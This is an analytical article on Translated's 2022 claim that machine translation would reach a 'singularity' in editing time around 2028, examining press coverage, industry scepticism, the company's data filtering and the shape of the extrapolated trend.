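# Reception and Criticism of Translated's Translation Singularity Claim

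## What did Translated predict, and how did the press and the industry respond?

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software. Translation companies commonly use it for a first draft, which a professional then checks and corrects in a step called post-editing. In 2022 the Italian company Translated used its own records of post-editing times to forecast that by about 2028, a top professional would need no more time to check a machine's draft than to check a colleague's. It called this point "singularity". To most people who know the word, it means the moment when artificial intelligence escapes human control, and within weeks of the full announcement, news sites outside the translation business were reporting how many years remained until that moment.

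The linguist Isabelle Andrieu and the computer scientist Marco Trombetti founded Translated in Rome in 1999. Trombetti, the chief executive, first showed the data in Orlando in September 2022. AMTA's proceedings, *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* (2022), list him as keynote speaker of the track for machine translation users and providers. Translated published the full account in December as *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*.

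### Seconds per word

The records come from Matecat, a program that shows translators a text one segment at a time. A segment is usually a sentence. Beside it Matecat places a suggested translation, either from an MT engine or from a translation memory (a store of earlier human translations), and times the translator's work on it. If the translator comes back later to change something, that time counts too. Time to Edit (TTE) is then a simple ratio:

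TTE = seconds spent checking and correcting the MT suggestion ÷ number of words in the source segment

A translator who spends 24 seconds on a 12-word sentence has a TTE of 2 seconds per word for that sentence, and the company averages these figures over a very large number of segments. Trombetti prefers this to the automatic scores that MT researchers use, such as BLEU, which measures how much the machine's wording overlaps with a human reference translation. He told the trade outlet Slator (2022) that two suggestions may both need no correction, yet one may be so awkward that the translator hesitates before approving it. TTE includes the time spent hesitating, which a count of changed words leaves out.

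By this measure, the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 in 2022. Translated said the averages fell in a surprisingly straight line. The company drew on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, but it filtered them heavily and limited them to six widely spoken European languages.

The line has a natural floor. A translator who looks at a flawless translation still has to read it and approve it, and Trombetti put that at about one second per word, or ten seconds for a ten-word sentence. If the average for MT came down to one second, there would on average be nothing left to correct. The date follows from simple arithmetic. A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is a little over a fifth of a second a year, so the remaining second should take not quite five years. The company was slightly more cautious: its press release, Translated's *The Speed of Progress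 Towards Singularity in AI*, gave "about six years". Warner, in *The Great Gap*, a 2023 feature for the trade magazine MultiLingual, put the crossing at around 2028 and quoted the company's head of content, Silvio Gulizia, as allowing anything from 2027 to 2029. (Anyone checking the sums should know that MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives the yearly decline as a little over a tenth of a second. That rate would push the date into the early 2030s, and it does not fit the article's own figures of three seconds in 2017 and just over two in 2022.)

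Trombetti has defined the singularity he predicted for 2028 in several ways. In the written report, it is the point at which checking a machine's translation takes as long as checking a colleague's translation that needs no editing. He gave Slator a simpler definition, in which the machine's draft is quicker to edit than a colleague's, and a stricter one that the company uses internally. The stricter one requires fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, delivery within 500 milliseconds, and a price below a thousandth of what a human charges. In *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity*, Wooten reports the same limits on speed and cost from the Orlando keynote, with "quicker to edit than a colleague's work" as the test of quality. The limit on cost is practical, since Trombetti said that a much larger model could already translate very well in 2022, but at ten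 times the price of a human, which nobody would pay.

To meet the five-error requirement in Translated's internal definition, a machine must match the quality of a translator and a reviewer together. By the company's own count, raw MT in 2022 had about 50 errors per thousand words, a top translator's corrected version had about 10, and a version also reviewed by a second professional had about 5. Machine output could therefore be as easy to edit as one good translator's work and still fall short of the definition. The famous graph would not show this shortfall because it plots only editing time.

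Trombetti also qualified the prediction, saying in TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) that it held "at least for the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity". Trombetti added that a few languages and subject areas had already reached that point and some rare ones might never reach it, and expected languages such as Nepali and Swahili to take much longer. This leaves a fairly modest forecast that reviewers would soon find little to change in ordinary text translated between major languages.

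### How a translation milestone became "the singularity"

In an interview for MultiLingual's *Marco Trombetti*, Translated's chief executive distinguished "language singularity" from singularity in AI, the point where machines are more intelligent than humans. He defined language singularity as the point where a professional translator is as happy with the machine's suggestion as with a fellow professional's. The word "language" is important to this distinction, but the company dropped it from the title of its report.

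In its announcement, Translated (2022) went further and claimed to be the first to measure the approach to singularity in AI, defining singularity as the time when "AI will equal human intelligence". Two sentences later, the announcement refers to "singularity in translation". Florian Faes, the host of Slator's podcast, said that the word "singularity" suggested Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who popularised the idea of runaway machine progress. Faes asked for something narrower and got the definitions above. But Trombetti had begun the interview by describing the aim as predicting singularity "in general, not just in the language". Reporters who confused the two meanings were repeating a confusion in the company's own statements.

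Even the announcement's definition, AI that equals human intelligence, describes what researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. The technological singularity of Kurzweil and science fiction goes further, to a point where humans can no longer control or predict progress. Headline writers could therefore use "singularity" for three different events. Translated also had a reason to like the grander reading, since it sells both MT and human translation. In the same weeks, Translated (2022) forecast that singularity would bring ten times more demand for professional translators and a hundred times more for MT.

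The claim to be first is also slightly inaccurate. Slator had earlier covered a survey from Yale and Oxford whose respondents expected machines to reach the level of an amateur translator by 2024. The method was new in 2022. Trombetti contrasted it with Kurzweil's, which started from the computing power and data that human-level AI would need. Translated instead extended a measured trend, without assuming what was needed.

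### The headlines

The trade press treated the report as news about machine translation. MultiLingual reported on the day of publication that machine translation was nearing human-like quality, and did not mention AGI. General technology sites did mention AGI, though their coverage varied.

TNW (The Next Web) published its article on 18 January 2023 after speaking to Trombetti. The headline uses "singularity" without qualification, but the article calls the singularity a vague concept, explains that Translated sets the milestone at a perfect translation, and reports the limits on languages and complexity. It briefly acknowledges that the claim would not convince every cynic and that Trombetti's definition "may be questionable". Of the three, only TNW told readers plainly that the company was using the word in its own sense.

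Popular Mechanics gave the story its widest circulation, under the headline "Humanity May Reach Singularity Within Just 7 Years, Trend Shows". The Greek site Protothema carried the same headline on 25 January. According to Futurism, Popular Mechanics relayed the idea that a machine able to match human translators might qualify as AGI, but also noted that researchers disagree about what AGI or the singularity would be. Futurism itself merged these meanings. It opened by describing an AI that upgrades itself faster and faster, and presented Translated's work as an estimate of how far off that is. It was "not totally convinced" that the work could date the singularity to 2030, because the company was looking mainly at one number from its own part of the AI industry.

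PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* fully merges Translated's forecast with the technological singularity. It defines the singularity as the moment after which technology replicates itself uncontrollably, and says Translated concludes that this will follow once machines match human translators. Translated's report contains a forecast about editing time and a remark about AGI, but it doesn't draw that conclusion or mention self-replication or obsolescence. PC Gamer also doubts that improvement in language models can predict an event with so many aspects. It half-jokingly questions whether command of language proves intelligence, citing people the writer has met.

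Both outlets that conflated the terms also rejected the result, but they were mostly rejecting a claim about runaway AI that the editing data could not have supported. Neither asked whether the data supported the narrower claim about translators.

The story kept returning, each time with fewer years to go. In August 2025, the blog post *Are We Five Years Away from AI Singularity?* (2025) still relied on the original eight years of edits. In March 2026, OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) gave editing time "today" as close to 2 seconds per word, which is the 2022 figure. Seven years from January 2023, five from August 2025 and four from March 2026 all lead to 2030, so the countdown shrank because time passed, not because of any new measurement. That date is also about two years off the company's own. If translators had still needed 2 seconds per word in March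 2026, the prediction would have been far off track, because Translated's trend line put the figure at roughly 1.3 by then.

Translated's own language has meanwhile become narrower. *The Future of AI Translation* uses the term "translation singularity" for the point at which AI consistently matches top human translators. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, about the company's newer translation model, charts progress towards "language singularity" in errors per thousand words rather than seconds. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), which announces the model's third version, includes neither a TTE figure nor a date for singularity.

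### Is translation a measure of general intelligence?

Translated's use of the word "singularity" rested on an argument about what translation requires. To translate "The vase would not go into the suitcase because it was too big" into French, a translator must decide which object "it" refers to, because the French word for vase is masculine and the one for suitcase is feminine. Grammar does not settle this, so the translator has to know something about vases and suitcases. Such cases are common in ordinary text, and they are why Translated wrote that language "requires accurate modeling of reality", more than any other narrow task in AI. If that is right, a machine that translates as well as the best humans must have a good model of the world, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. The fall in editing time would then measure progress towards general intelligence.

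Translated's claims about translation and AGI varied in strength. According to its report, many AI researchers believe that solving translation is "the closest thing" to producing AGI; according to its press release, they believe the two are equivalent. Neither text names the researchers. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the blog of ModernMT, Translated's MT product, calls MT a good proxy for AGI because it is "AI-complete", meaning so hard that solving it would require general intelligence. Rolling Out (2025) repeated a version of the argument more than two years later.

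Sciencing's *We Have No Idea What Happens After Technological Singularity* has the fullest reply in the popular press. It argues that software that translates as well as a person is narrow AI performing one task at a human level, not AGI, and that AGI, if it did arrive, would only be a forerunner of the singularity. OKDIARIO, despite its urgent headline, also warned that near-human translation is not AGI.

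The disagreement is about how much of translation has to be solved. Translating any text at all, including a legal brief, a pun or a poem in a language with few written records, would plausibly require something close to general intelligence, and only this version of the task deserves to be called AI-complete. Trombetti's forecast covers the top ten languages and text of average complexity. A system could reach one second per word there by being very good at common constructions and familiar subjects, without handling harder text. These limits make the prediction credible, but they also mean that fulfilling it would not require AGI.

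In July 2026, Translated reported that its specialized system Lara 3 had narrowly outperformed general-purpose models such as Fable-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a public translation benchmark in the company's own blind human evaluations. This later result also suggests that a system can lead in translation without being more generally intelligent.

Trombetti also made a more defensible argument that does not depend on translation being AI-complete. Trombetti told TNW that MT is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI" because the field tends to try out methods early. The best example is the Transformer, the neural network design that researchers first applied to MT and that OpenAI later used for its GPT models. This is a fair point about where techniques come from, but it gives no reason to think that seconds per word can be converted into years until AGI.

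### What the language industry made of it

People in the trade had heard similar claims before. Warner recalls that researchers from Georgetown University and IBM, who demonstrated Russian–English MT in the early 1950s, claimed in 1954 that they would perfect it within five years. ModernMT harshly criticizes Google's 2016 claims of near-human quality, which relied on amateur translators' judgments of a few hundred news sentences. Critics also quickly challenged Microsoft's 2018 announcement that its Chinese–English system had reached human parity, meaning that judges rate machine and human translations as equal in quality. So the specialists Warner interviewed talked more about parity than about singularity.

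Konstantin Dranch, co-founder of the MT consultancy Custom.MT, said, "Human parity is already here, it is simply not very evenly distributed." Dranch thought MT into Romance languages was better than the work of many language learners, but found its Turkish unimpressive. This unevenness agrees with what Trombetti said about languages. However, Dranch compared MT with learners, while Translated's standard is the top professional, and a machine can beat many students long before it reaches that level.

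Olga Beregovaya, vice president of AI and MT at the translation technology company Smartling, also thought parity was very close, but she wanted the industry to redefine the term. The traditional criteria are fluency (how well the text reads) and adequacy (how well it keeps the meaning). By 2023 the best systems did well on both but still had trouble with homonyms, heavily structured content, and advertising copy that has to be reinvented for another market. They also sometimes produced words with no basis in the source. Beregovaya expected people to keep checking translations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, where a mistake can carry heavy liability.

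The firmest sceptic was Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the wind turbine maker ENERCON. Kurz buys translation rather than selling it, which may partly explain the scepticism. Kurz warned that readers mistake fluent output for correct output, and that the same engine may do well on one text and badly on the next. Kurz mainly wanted the industry to judge machines by the standards it applies to people, such as whether they can read and follow a client's style guide, instead of the measures designed for MT that it now uses. The style guide example is dated, since Lara 3 accepts glossaries and style guides, but TTE meets the broader demand only in part. It measures the time a working professional spends making a text fit for delivery, which is closer to a human standard than BLEU is. But an average of one second per word could hide the inconsistency Kurz complained of, because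 thousands of sentences that need little editing could outweigh a few disastrous ones.

Predictions about jobs were broadly similar. Translated insisted that machines "won't ever replace humans", although Trombetti told Slator that the industry would eventually run everything through MT first, with translators improving the machine afterwards. He expected many translators to become cultural mediators. Jane Nemcova, a former managing director of Lionbridge AI who teaches at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, also foresaw a shift towards cultural work, and a larger role for sensitivity readers who catch prejudice in the output. These predictions came from people who make their living in the field, and none of them offered figures on employment.

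Wooten, a co-founder of the company AccuLing and a former court interpreter, took Trombetti's definition literally and found it useful because it was so limited: machines would take over the first draft, but the rest of the process would remain. Wooten listed some twenty skills needed around that draft, including preparing source texts, customising engines, training post-editors and designing measures of quality, and argued that translators should already be selling them. Wooten thought machines would probably take over some of these tasks too, beginning with the cleaning of training data.

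## Does editing time measure translation quality, and which data were left out?

Hardly anyone who reported or disputed the forecast examined how Translated made its graph. The company averaged the editing times for a selected set of sentences and treated a fall in that average as a rise in quality. The selection favors the company less than a skeptical reader might expect, but it excludes every sentence the machine translated correctly, even though the forecast is about those sentences.

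### The case for timing translators

In 2011, Translated chose TTE over both BLEU and edit distance, which counts the changes that turn the machine's version into the finished one. Neither score reflects how long a translator may spend thinking about a sentence that is one character away from correct. The company argues that researchers rely on automatic scores because they have never had this many timings from paid work.

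Independent evidence supports the company on edit distance. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed production records from another translation company, TranslateMedia. Post-editing speed correlated only moderately with the amount of machine text changed (−0.37, where −1 would mean that more editing always went with slower work). The correlation weakened to −0.19 when Terribile also counted changes to translation-memory matches.

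A much smaller experiment by Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, supports the same conclusion. Four literary translators edited Italian machine translations of excerpts from a Margaret Atwood novel. Drafts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 needed about the same amount of change, but the translators spent 120 minutes on the GPT-3.5 drafts and 64 on the GPT-4 ones. Translating from scratch took 116 minutes. With only four translators, some of the gap between the two models may be due to chance, but counting edits would not have shown it.

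Time measures effort better than edits do, but it is a less certain measure of quality, because a translator can finish quickly either because the draft is good or because its mistakes went unnoticed. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) planted critical errors, such as serious omissions, in machine translations from English into Dutch. Eight professionals fixed 62.5% of these errors when editing normally, and about 90% when the program highlighted doubtful passages, which the researchers made sure included all the planted errors. Average speed was practically the same with and without highlights, so nobody could have told from the timings that normal editing had left more than a third of the planted errors in place.

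### Seven filters

Translated partly addresses this problem by keeping only jobs "delivered at a high level of quality", one of the seven filters it applied. The well-known figure of 2 billion edits is the number collected before filtering, and the company doesn't state how many remained.

A filter that works the same way every year moves the whole line up or down. It changes the slope only if the discarded sentences become more or less common over the years, or change in kind. Translated doesn't give the size of any of these effects, so the directions below are inferences.

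| Translated's choice | Effect on the average | Likely effect on the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Keep six target languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | Lowers it, since MT is strong in these | None for these six; says little about others |
| Keep completed, high-quality jobs | Unclear | Guards against a fall caused by careless work |
| Keep only sentences without a translation-memory match | Probably raises it, since repetitive text is easier | Understates it if growing memories absorb more of the easy text |
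| Remove sentences with no edits | Raises it | Usually understates it |
| Remove sentences above 10 seconds per word | Lowers it | Understates it if poor early MT produced more of them |
| Remove adaptation between variants, such as British to American English | Raises it | Small, unless the share of such work changed |
| Remove large customers' jobs, which use customised engines and memories | Raises it; Translated says editing there is far quicker than average | Understates it if customised engines improved faster |

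The filters offer little evidence that Translated picked its data to make progress look faster. Several of them remove quick, easy work, and the ten-second limit probably removed more from the early years than from the later ones. However, that limit also excludes sentences of what the company calls "unusually high complexity", where MT is most likely to perform poorly.

Timing records contain impossibly fast entries as well as slow ones, but Translated mentions no lower limit on editing time that would catch the fast ones. In Terribile's data, one English–Polish job ran at 9,721 words an hour, about a third of a second per word, although the translator had changed nearly a fifth of the text.

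Of the exclusions, the removal of unedited sentences matters most. Translated removed them because they "don't provide information about TTE", but approving a flawless sentence also takes time. Suppose unedited sentences take 1 second per word and edited ones take 3. If better MT raises the unedited share from 40% to 60%, the average for all sentences falls by almost a fifth, from 2.2 seconds per word to 1.8, while the average for edited sentences alone stays at 3.

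The filtered average could even rise. Suppose a third of the edited sentences had needed only light fixes, at 2 seconds per word, and the rest took 3.5, which also averages 3. If the machine improves until the light cases need no fixes, they drop out of the sample and the filtered average rises to 3.5, so the graph shows translators slowing down even though they are saving time.

The fall from 3.5 seconds to 2 therefore happened despite a filter that tends to hide progress, which counts in Translated's favour. But the one-second threshold describes sentences that need no editing, and Translated removes those from the MT series. Translators changed something in every sentence that remains, so for the published average to reach one second, they would have to correct flawed sentences as fast as they approve flawless ones. They might come close on long sentences with one small error, but it seems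 unlikely that they could do so on average.

In the example above, a machine that got 95% of sentences right would bring the average over all sentences down to 1.1 seconds, while the filtered line would stay at 3. A filtered line that levelled off well above one second would therefore not prove that MT had stopped improving. A better test would include the unedited sentences. Translated evidently has timings for flawless translations, because it cites them in defence of its method.

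### What else changed between 2015 and 2022

Translated's records come from ordinary business, so other things changed along with the quality of the machine translation. Translators could choose their engine, and the data come from Google's statistical system in 2015 and 2016, then Google's neural system, then increasingly Translated's own ModernMT, introduced in 2018. ModernMT adapts by learning from a translator's corrections during the work. Some of the time saved with it therefore comes from suggestions that already follow that translator's preferences, and a colleague seeing the same engine's raw output for the first time might not save that time.

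The company discusses two other influences and calls both negligible. One is its editing program, Matecat, which changed over the period. If a better program had made all work faster, translators should also have become quicker at approving perfect translations, but Translated reports that those times stayed stable. This is a good check on general speed, though it would miss improvements that help only with corrections, such as a quicker way to look up a term. The company also says the program's effect is an order of magnitude smaller than a typical TTE, but the change in TTE is a more relevant comparison. An effect of 0.2 or 0.3 seconds is small beside an average of 2 or 3 seconds, yet it would be 13 to 20% of the 1.5-second fall.

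Time to Edit (TTE) also depends on the translators. Translated replies that the error rate in their finished work did not change significantly, which is evidence that they didn't get faster by being less careful. It doesn't rule out that they got faster through practice, since post-editing is a skill and some of them may have had years to learn it, or that different translators did the work. The company assigns jobs using T-Rank, a system that ranks over 500,000 freelancers on more than 30 factors, including punctuality. If T-Rank became better at finding quick translators, TTE would fall even if machine translation did not improve.

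Editing times differ enough between translators for this to matter. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recorded 24 professionals, recruited with Translated's help, as they edited machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Its statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times when it included the translator and the segment, and 41% when it did not.

Editing time depends on the text as well as the translator, and Translated has not addressed how its mix of texts may have changed. In the Dutch experiment by van Tellingen and colleagues, professionals spent an average of 69 seconds on a news sentence and 53 on a biomedical one. If cheaper translation led customers to send a larger share of simple texts between 2015 and 2022, that shift caused part of the fall in TTE. The texts could also have become harder, which would hide some of the progress in machine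 translation.

Translated says that averaging over many segments gives an accurate estimate "with low variance". Averaging over millions of sentences does reduce random noise, such as a translator stopping to take a phone call. But a gradual shift in translators or texts affects the average just as much however large the sample is. To separate such shifts from better MT, an outsider would need yearly counts broken down by language and type of text, and ideally editing times for the same translators from year to year.

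On its MT blog, ModernMT, Translated refers readers to its web article for the research "in detail". That article contains no error margins, yearly sample sizes or downloadable data, and no methods paper seems to have followed. Translated's *Machine Translation in 2026* still calls TTE "the metric that matters".

### Do better machines make for faster editing?

If editing time tracks quality, translators should finish sooner when the machine translation is better. Marina Sanchez-Torron and Philipp Koehn found this in their 2016 paper, *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*. They tested nine older statistical systems, which they had deliberately made worse by different amounts. Each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.16 seconds less editing time per word, or 3 to 4%.

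*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on neural systems, which found no such clear relationship. Fifteen professionals edited Czech versions of 99 English segments from news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. The drafts came from 13 MT systems. For comparison, the researchers included an existing human translation, which the editors could not tell apart from the machine drafts, and some untranslated English to translate from scratch. Seventeen other professionals then revised the results.

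The human translation was the quickest to edit, at 3.2 seconds per word. The machine drafts took between 4.1 and 8.3 seconds per word, and these times had little to do with their BLEU scores. Drafts from the system with the lowest score, 25, took 5.1 seconds. Drafts from one of the best systems, with a score of 37, took 6.5 seconds, longer than translating from scratch (6.0). Across all the systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 seconds more editing per word, but among the best eight it was associated with 0.51 seconds less. The researchers took this contradiction as a sign of how uncertain the relationship is.

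The researchers also warn that the choice of filter for pauses had a significant impact on the results. One recorded time was 1,482 seconds per word, presumably because someone had taken a break, so they counted no more than ten seconds per word for the pause before the first edit. Translated's ten-second rule is stricter, since it discards the whole sentence when the total time is too long. The company has not shown how its line would change with a different limit, such as eight or fifteen seconds.

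In the revision stage, the revisers received the edited texts, along with the human translation and one system's output, both unedited. They spent 5.3 seconds per word on the human translation and 4.0 on the machine output. This bears directly on Translated's threshold, because by checking time alone the machine had already overtaken the human. Yet the revisers marked worse errors in the machine output, with an average severity of 0.83 per sentence against 0.59 for the human translation. The ranking by time was the reverse for the first group of professionals, who were asked to edit and not just to revise. They had needed 3.2 seconds per word for the same human translation and 8.0 for the same machine output.

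The study was small, so chance could have strongly affected its results. Each system's drafts went to eight editors, one document each, so a single slow editor could make a good system look bad. Most of the systems were also versions of one design with similar scores. Translated's trend line covers a much bigger change, from statistical MT to adaptive neural MT, and editing time may still track quality across that change even if it doesn't among similar systems.

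*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) offers some evidence that editing time reflects translation quality, at least when machines differ widely. In the experiment, 300 professionals translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, most of them with one of 13 language models and the rest without AI. Translators using a model took 12.3% less time for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it, and graders gave their work higher marks.

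But the benefit was very uneven. Translators who had been slow in an initial test without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Speed in one test is a rough guide to skill, and Merali recruited on the freelance sites Fiverr and Freelancer. Still, Translated's forecast is about top professionals, and a better machine may save the least time for people who are already fast.

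### Two seconds per word at another company

Terribile's study allows a comparison between Translated's figures and those of a competitor, TranslateMedia. It covers 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or post-edited between January 2019 and June 2021. A second professional revises every text at TranslateMedia, so the records also include revision times. The ranges below cover the middle half of all jobs.

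| Task | Words per hour | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 330–820 | 10.9–4.4 |
| Post-editing MT | 530–1,440 | 6.8–2.5 |
| Revising a human translation | 1,200–3,870 | 3.0–0.9 |
| Revising a post-edited translation | 1,990–5,540 | 1.8–0.6 |

Translated's 2 seconds per word equals 1,800 words an hour, which is faster than at least three-quarters of the post-editing jobs at TranslateMedia. This holds for each of Translated's six target languages. Even from English into French, the fastest of them, the typical range ended at 1,610 words an hour. The dates explain some of the difference, because Translated's figure in 2020 was about 2.4 seconds per word, or 1,500 words an hour, though that is still just above the top of the overall typical range.

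Terribile counted translation-memory matches and left out idle periods over two minutes, both of which should make TranslateMedia's translators look faster. But 86% of their post-editing was marketing copy, which is hard to translate well, and nobody had removed the slowest sentences. Two seconds per word is believable for selected translators working on ordinary sentences, but it was not the industry's normal pace.

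Trombetti's one-second threshold, his estimate of the time needed to check each word of good work, is more realistic. It equals 3,600 words an hour, which is within both ranges for revision. But this time may not be fixed. TranslateMedia's revisers worked on average 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the company's quality standard and pay were the same for both. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or that revisers took them less seriously and checked them less carefully. The records don't show which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty applies to Translated's timings.

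Translated has also published only averages, which extreme values can distort. Post-editing from English into Polish appeared 18% faster on average than translating from scratch. When Terribile excluded the extreme values, it was 4% slower, a figure that covers 89% of the post-editing jobs.

Studies of editing with large language models are still small. The Dutch translators in *Smarter edits?* edited 1.65 to 1.71 characters of English per second. At about six characters per word, including the space, that is roughly 3.5 seconds per word, much slower than Translated's 2022 average. However, they were timed from opening the file to saving it, which included research that Matecat might not count, and the translations came from a fairly small open model. In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professionals worked on official documents in English and Spanish.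 Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, with similar final quality, and GPT-4's translations scored higher than those of DeepL and Google Translate. None of these experiments used a model close to the best of 2026. Terribile has promised results on translation with language models, which could be the first independent check of Translated's trend.

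## Can the falling line be extended to one second?

Even if editing time does track quality and the filters did no harm, the date still depends on the curve's shape after 2022. Several different curves fit the data from the seven years before that almost equally well.

### Three curves through two points

The Next Web (2023) printed the two figures that most readers saw, 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022. The calculations below use only those two figures to illustrate the problem, whereas Translated's own fit used the full series.

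A straight line through the two points falls by 0.214 seconds a year. It reaches one second in late 2026 or in 2027, depending on which part of 2022 the later figure belongs to, and zero around 2031. Even a perfect translation takes time to read, so the decline must slow before it reaches zero. The forecast holds only if the line stays straight until it is close to the time that reading alone takes.

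Editing time might instead fall by a constant percentage, which for these two points is about 7.7% a year. That curve reaches one second around 2030 or 2031, but it too eventually falls below the time needed for reading. A more realistic curve treats one second as a floor and shrinks only the time above it, which is roughly the time spent correcting. That excess fell from 2.5 seconds in 2015 to 1 second in 2022, or about 12% a year, and if it kept falling at that rate, editing time would approach one second but never reach it.

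| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage | Towards a one-second floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2018 | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| 2022 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2025 | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| 2028 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| 2031 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| 2039 | below zero | 0.51 | 1.11 |

Between 2015 and 2022 these curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart. Translated could perhaps distinguish them using all its data, but a reader of the published graph could not do so confidently. By 2025 the gap is about 0.3 seconds, so one comparable average from a recent year would be better evidence of the shape than the whole original graph.

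The floor curve's date also depends heavily on what counts as equal checking time, for which Translated's report sets no margin. The curve comes within a quarter of a second of equal in 2032 or 2033, but not within a tenth of a second until about 2039.

One older figure supports the straight line. Trombetti told Slator that the average had been 4.55 seconds in 2007. The year is probably a mistake, since in the same interview he dated the start of Matecat to about 2010. The straight line, extended backwards, reaches 4.55 seconds in 2010, when the constant-percentage curve would be at 5.2 and the floor curve at 5.8. If he did mean 2007, both curves would be even further off. The figure is a single number from an interview and may not have been filtered in the same way as the rest, but it suggests that progress had not begun to slow by 2022.

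### What would keep the line straight?

Logrus Global, another language company, objected to the extrapolation soon after Trombetti showed the graph at a Slator conference. Its article *The path to signularity is not linear* argues that the cost of improving an AI system grows exponentially with each halving of its error rate, so progress must slow. The article draws a flattening red curve over Trombetti's line and adds that singularity "may never be achieved". It concedes that many curves would fit the data and rules out only a straight line.

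Logrus backed this up with its own experiment. It fine-tuned a small MT model, Marian, and a very large one from Meta by training them further on selected text. It then scored both with hLEPOR, an automatic measure similar to BLEU.

| Model | Parameters, as Logrus gives them | hLEPOR before fine-tuning | hLEPOR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | 7.6 million | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Meta's WMT21 model | 4.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.60 |

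A model some 600 times larger therefore gained 0.11 points. That is a small gain for such an increase in size, but two systems give only one difference, which can't show whether a curve is flattening. Nobody knows how to convert hLEPOR into seconds, and BLEU was a poor guide to editing time in the study by Zouhar and colleagues. Size may well add little, as Logrus says, but the table also shows a result Logrus did not discuss. Fine-tuning the small model, which takes little compute, helped slightly more than replacing it with the larger one without fine-tuning, and Translated built ModernMT around adaptation.

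Merali's experiment gives better evidence of diminishing returns, because it measured time. If each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3%, the experiment's average, getting from 2 seconds to 1 would take a little over five such increases, or nearly 200,000 times the computing power. Better algorithms and data could reduce the amount needed.

Translated accepts that returns diminish. In its 2022 report, it suggested that each unit of progress "requires exponentially more resources than the previous unit", and that the line stays straight because the resources grow exponentially too. It listed computing power, which it said doubled every two years; the volume of translated text, growing 6.2% a year; and the efficiency of training algorithms, which had improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The company called this an initial hypothesis. Mathematically, it would produce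 a straight line, because if every further tenth of a second takes twice the resources of the one before, and resources double at regular intervals, translators save another tenth of a second in each interval.

But Logrus's rule is about halvings of the remaining correction time. If each halving takes ten times the resources of the last one, resources that grow tenfold at regular intervals halve the correction time in each interval, which produces the floor curve. Under this rule, even uninterrupted exponential growth in resources would not keep the line straight. Neither company has shown which rule is correct, and under both, progress slows further if resources stop growing so fast.

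Data was the weakest of Translated's three inputs from the start. At 6.2% a year, the volume of translated text takes more than eleven years to double, and Trombetti told Slator in 2022 that text from the web could no longer improve machine translation: "We've reached the plateau there." He was relying on translators' corrections to make up for this. Computing power was easier to buy. Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) reports that the company trained Lara, its large language model for translation, with 1.2 million hours of GPU time and planned to use 20 million in 2025. That 17-fold increase in about a year would far exceed the growth the hypothesis assumed, but it would be far too fast to repeat many times.

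The smoothness of the past trend is another reason for caution. Translated had expected sudden drops when neural networks and then the Transformer arrived, and was surprised to find none. It thinks translators switched engines when they chose to, which spread out each improvement. If so, the straight line spans several separate inventions, and extending it to one second assumes that the next invention will arrive in time to continue the trend.

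Large language models could have been that invention. Translated's published series ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't measure their effect. Models that can use the context of a whole document might have made the line steeper, in which case 2028 would have been too late.

Trombetti's confidence about the final decline to one second varied. He told Slator that other people talked about a plateau "but we don't see it". In MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*, he allowed that the approach might be more complex and "take more years".

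### The forecast's record so far

By November 2024, Translated was predicting a faster fall in checking time. Its *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) announced that the company expected to reach language singularity, still defined by checking time, in 2025 with a more powerful version of Lara. In *Translator aims for singularity*, an article for the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, P.Sold quotes Trombetti as promising "one second per word" for the following year.

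Getting from 2 seconds in 2022 to 1 in 2025 would have required a fall of 0.33 seconds a year, about one and a half times the original rate. Translated supported the new date with error counts instead of editing times. Trombetti told P.Sold that the company's MT had dropped from 11 errors per thousand words to 2.5 in a year. In February 2025, Translated (2025) repeated the prediction at a launch in Paris, now with a deadline of "by the end of 2025".

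Translated released the new version in June. Its *Introducing Lara V2* (2025) reports that linguists preferred the new model's output to the previous model's, and mentions neither singularity nor editing time. In November the company added a slower reasoning model, Lara Think. Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding* (2025) describes it as "approaching single-pass human translation quality" for user-generated content in the most widely spoken languages. Single-pass means the work of one translator with no reviewer, which falls short of Trombetti's strict internal definition. Lara Think is also too slow and too expensive for that definition, since it takes up to ten seconds and costs about as much as a professional translator.

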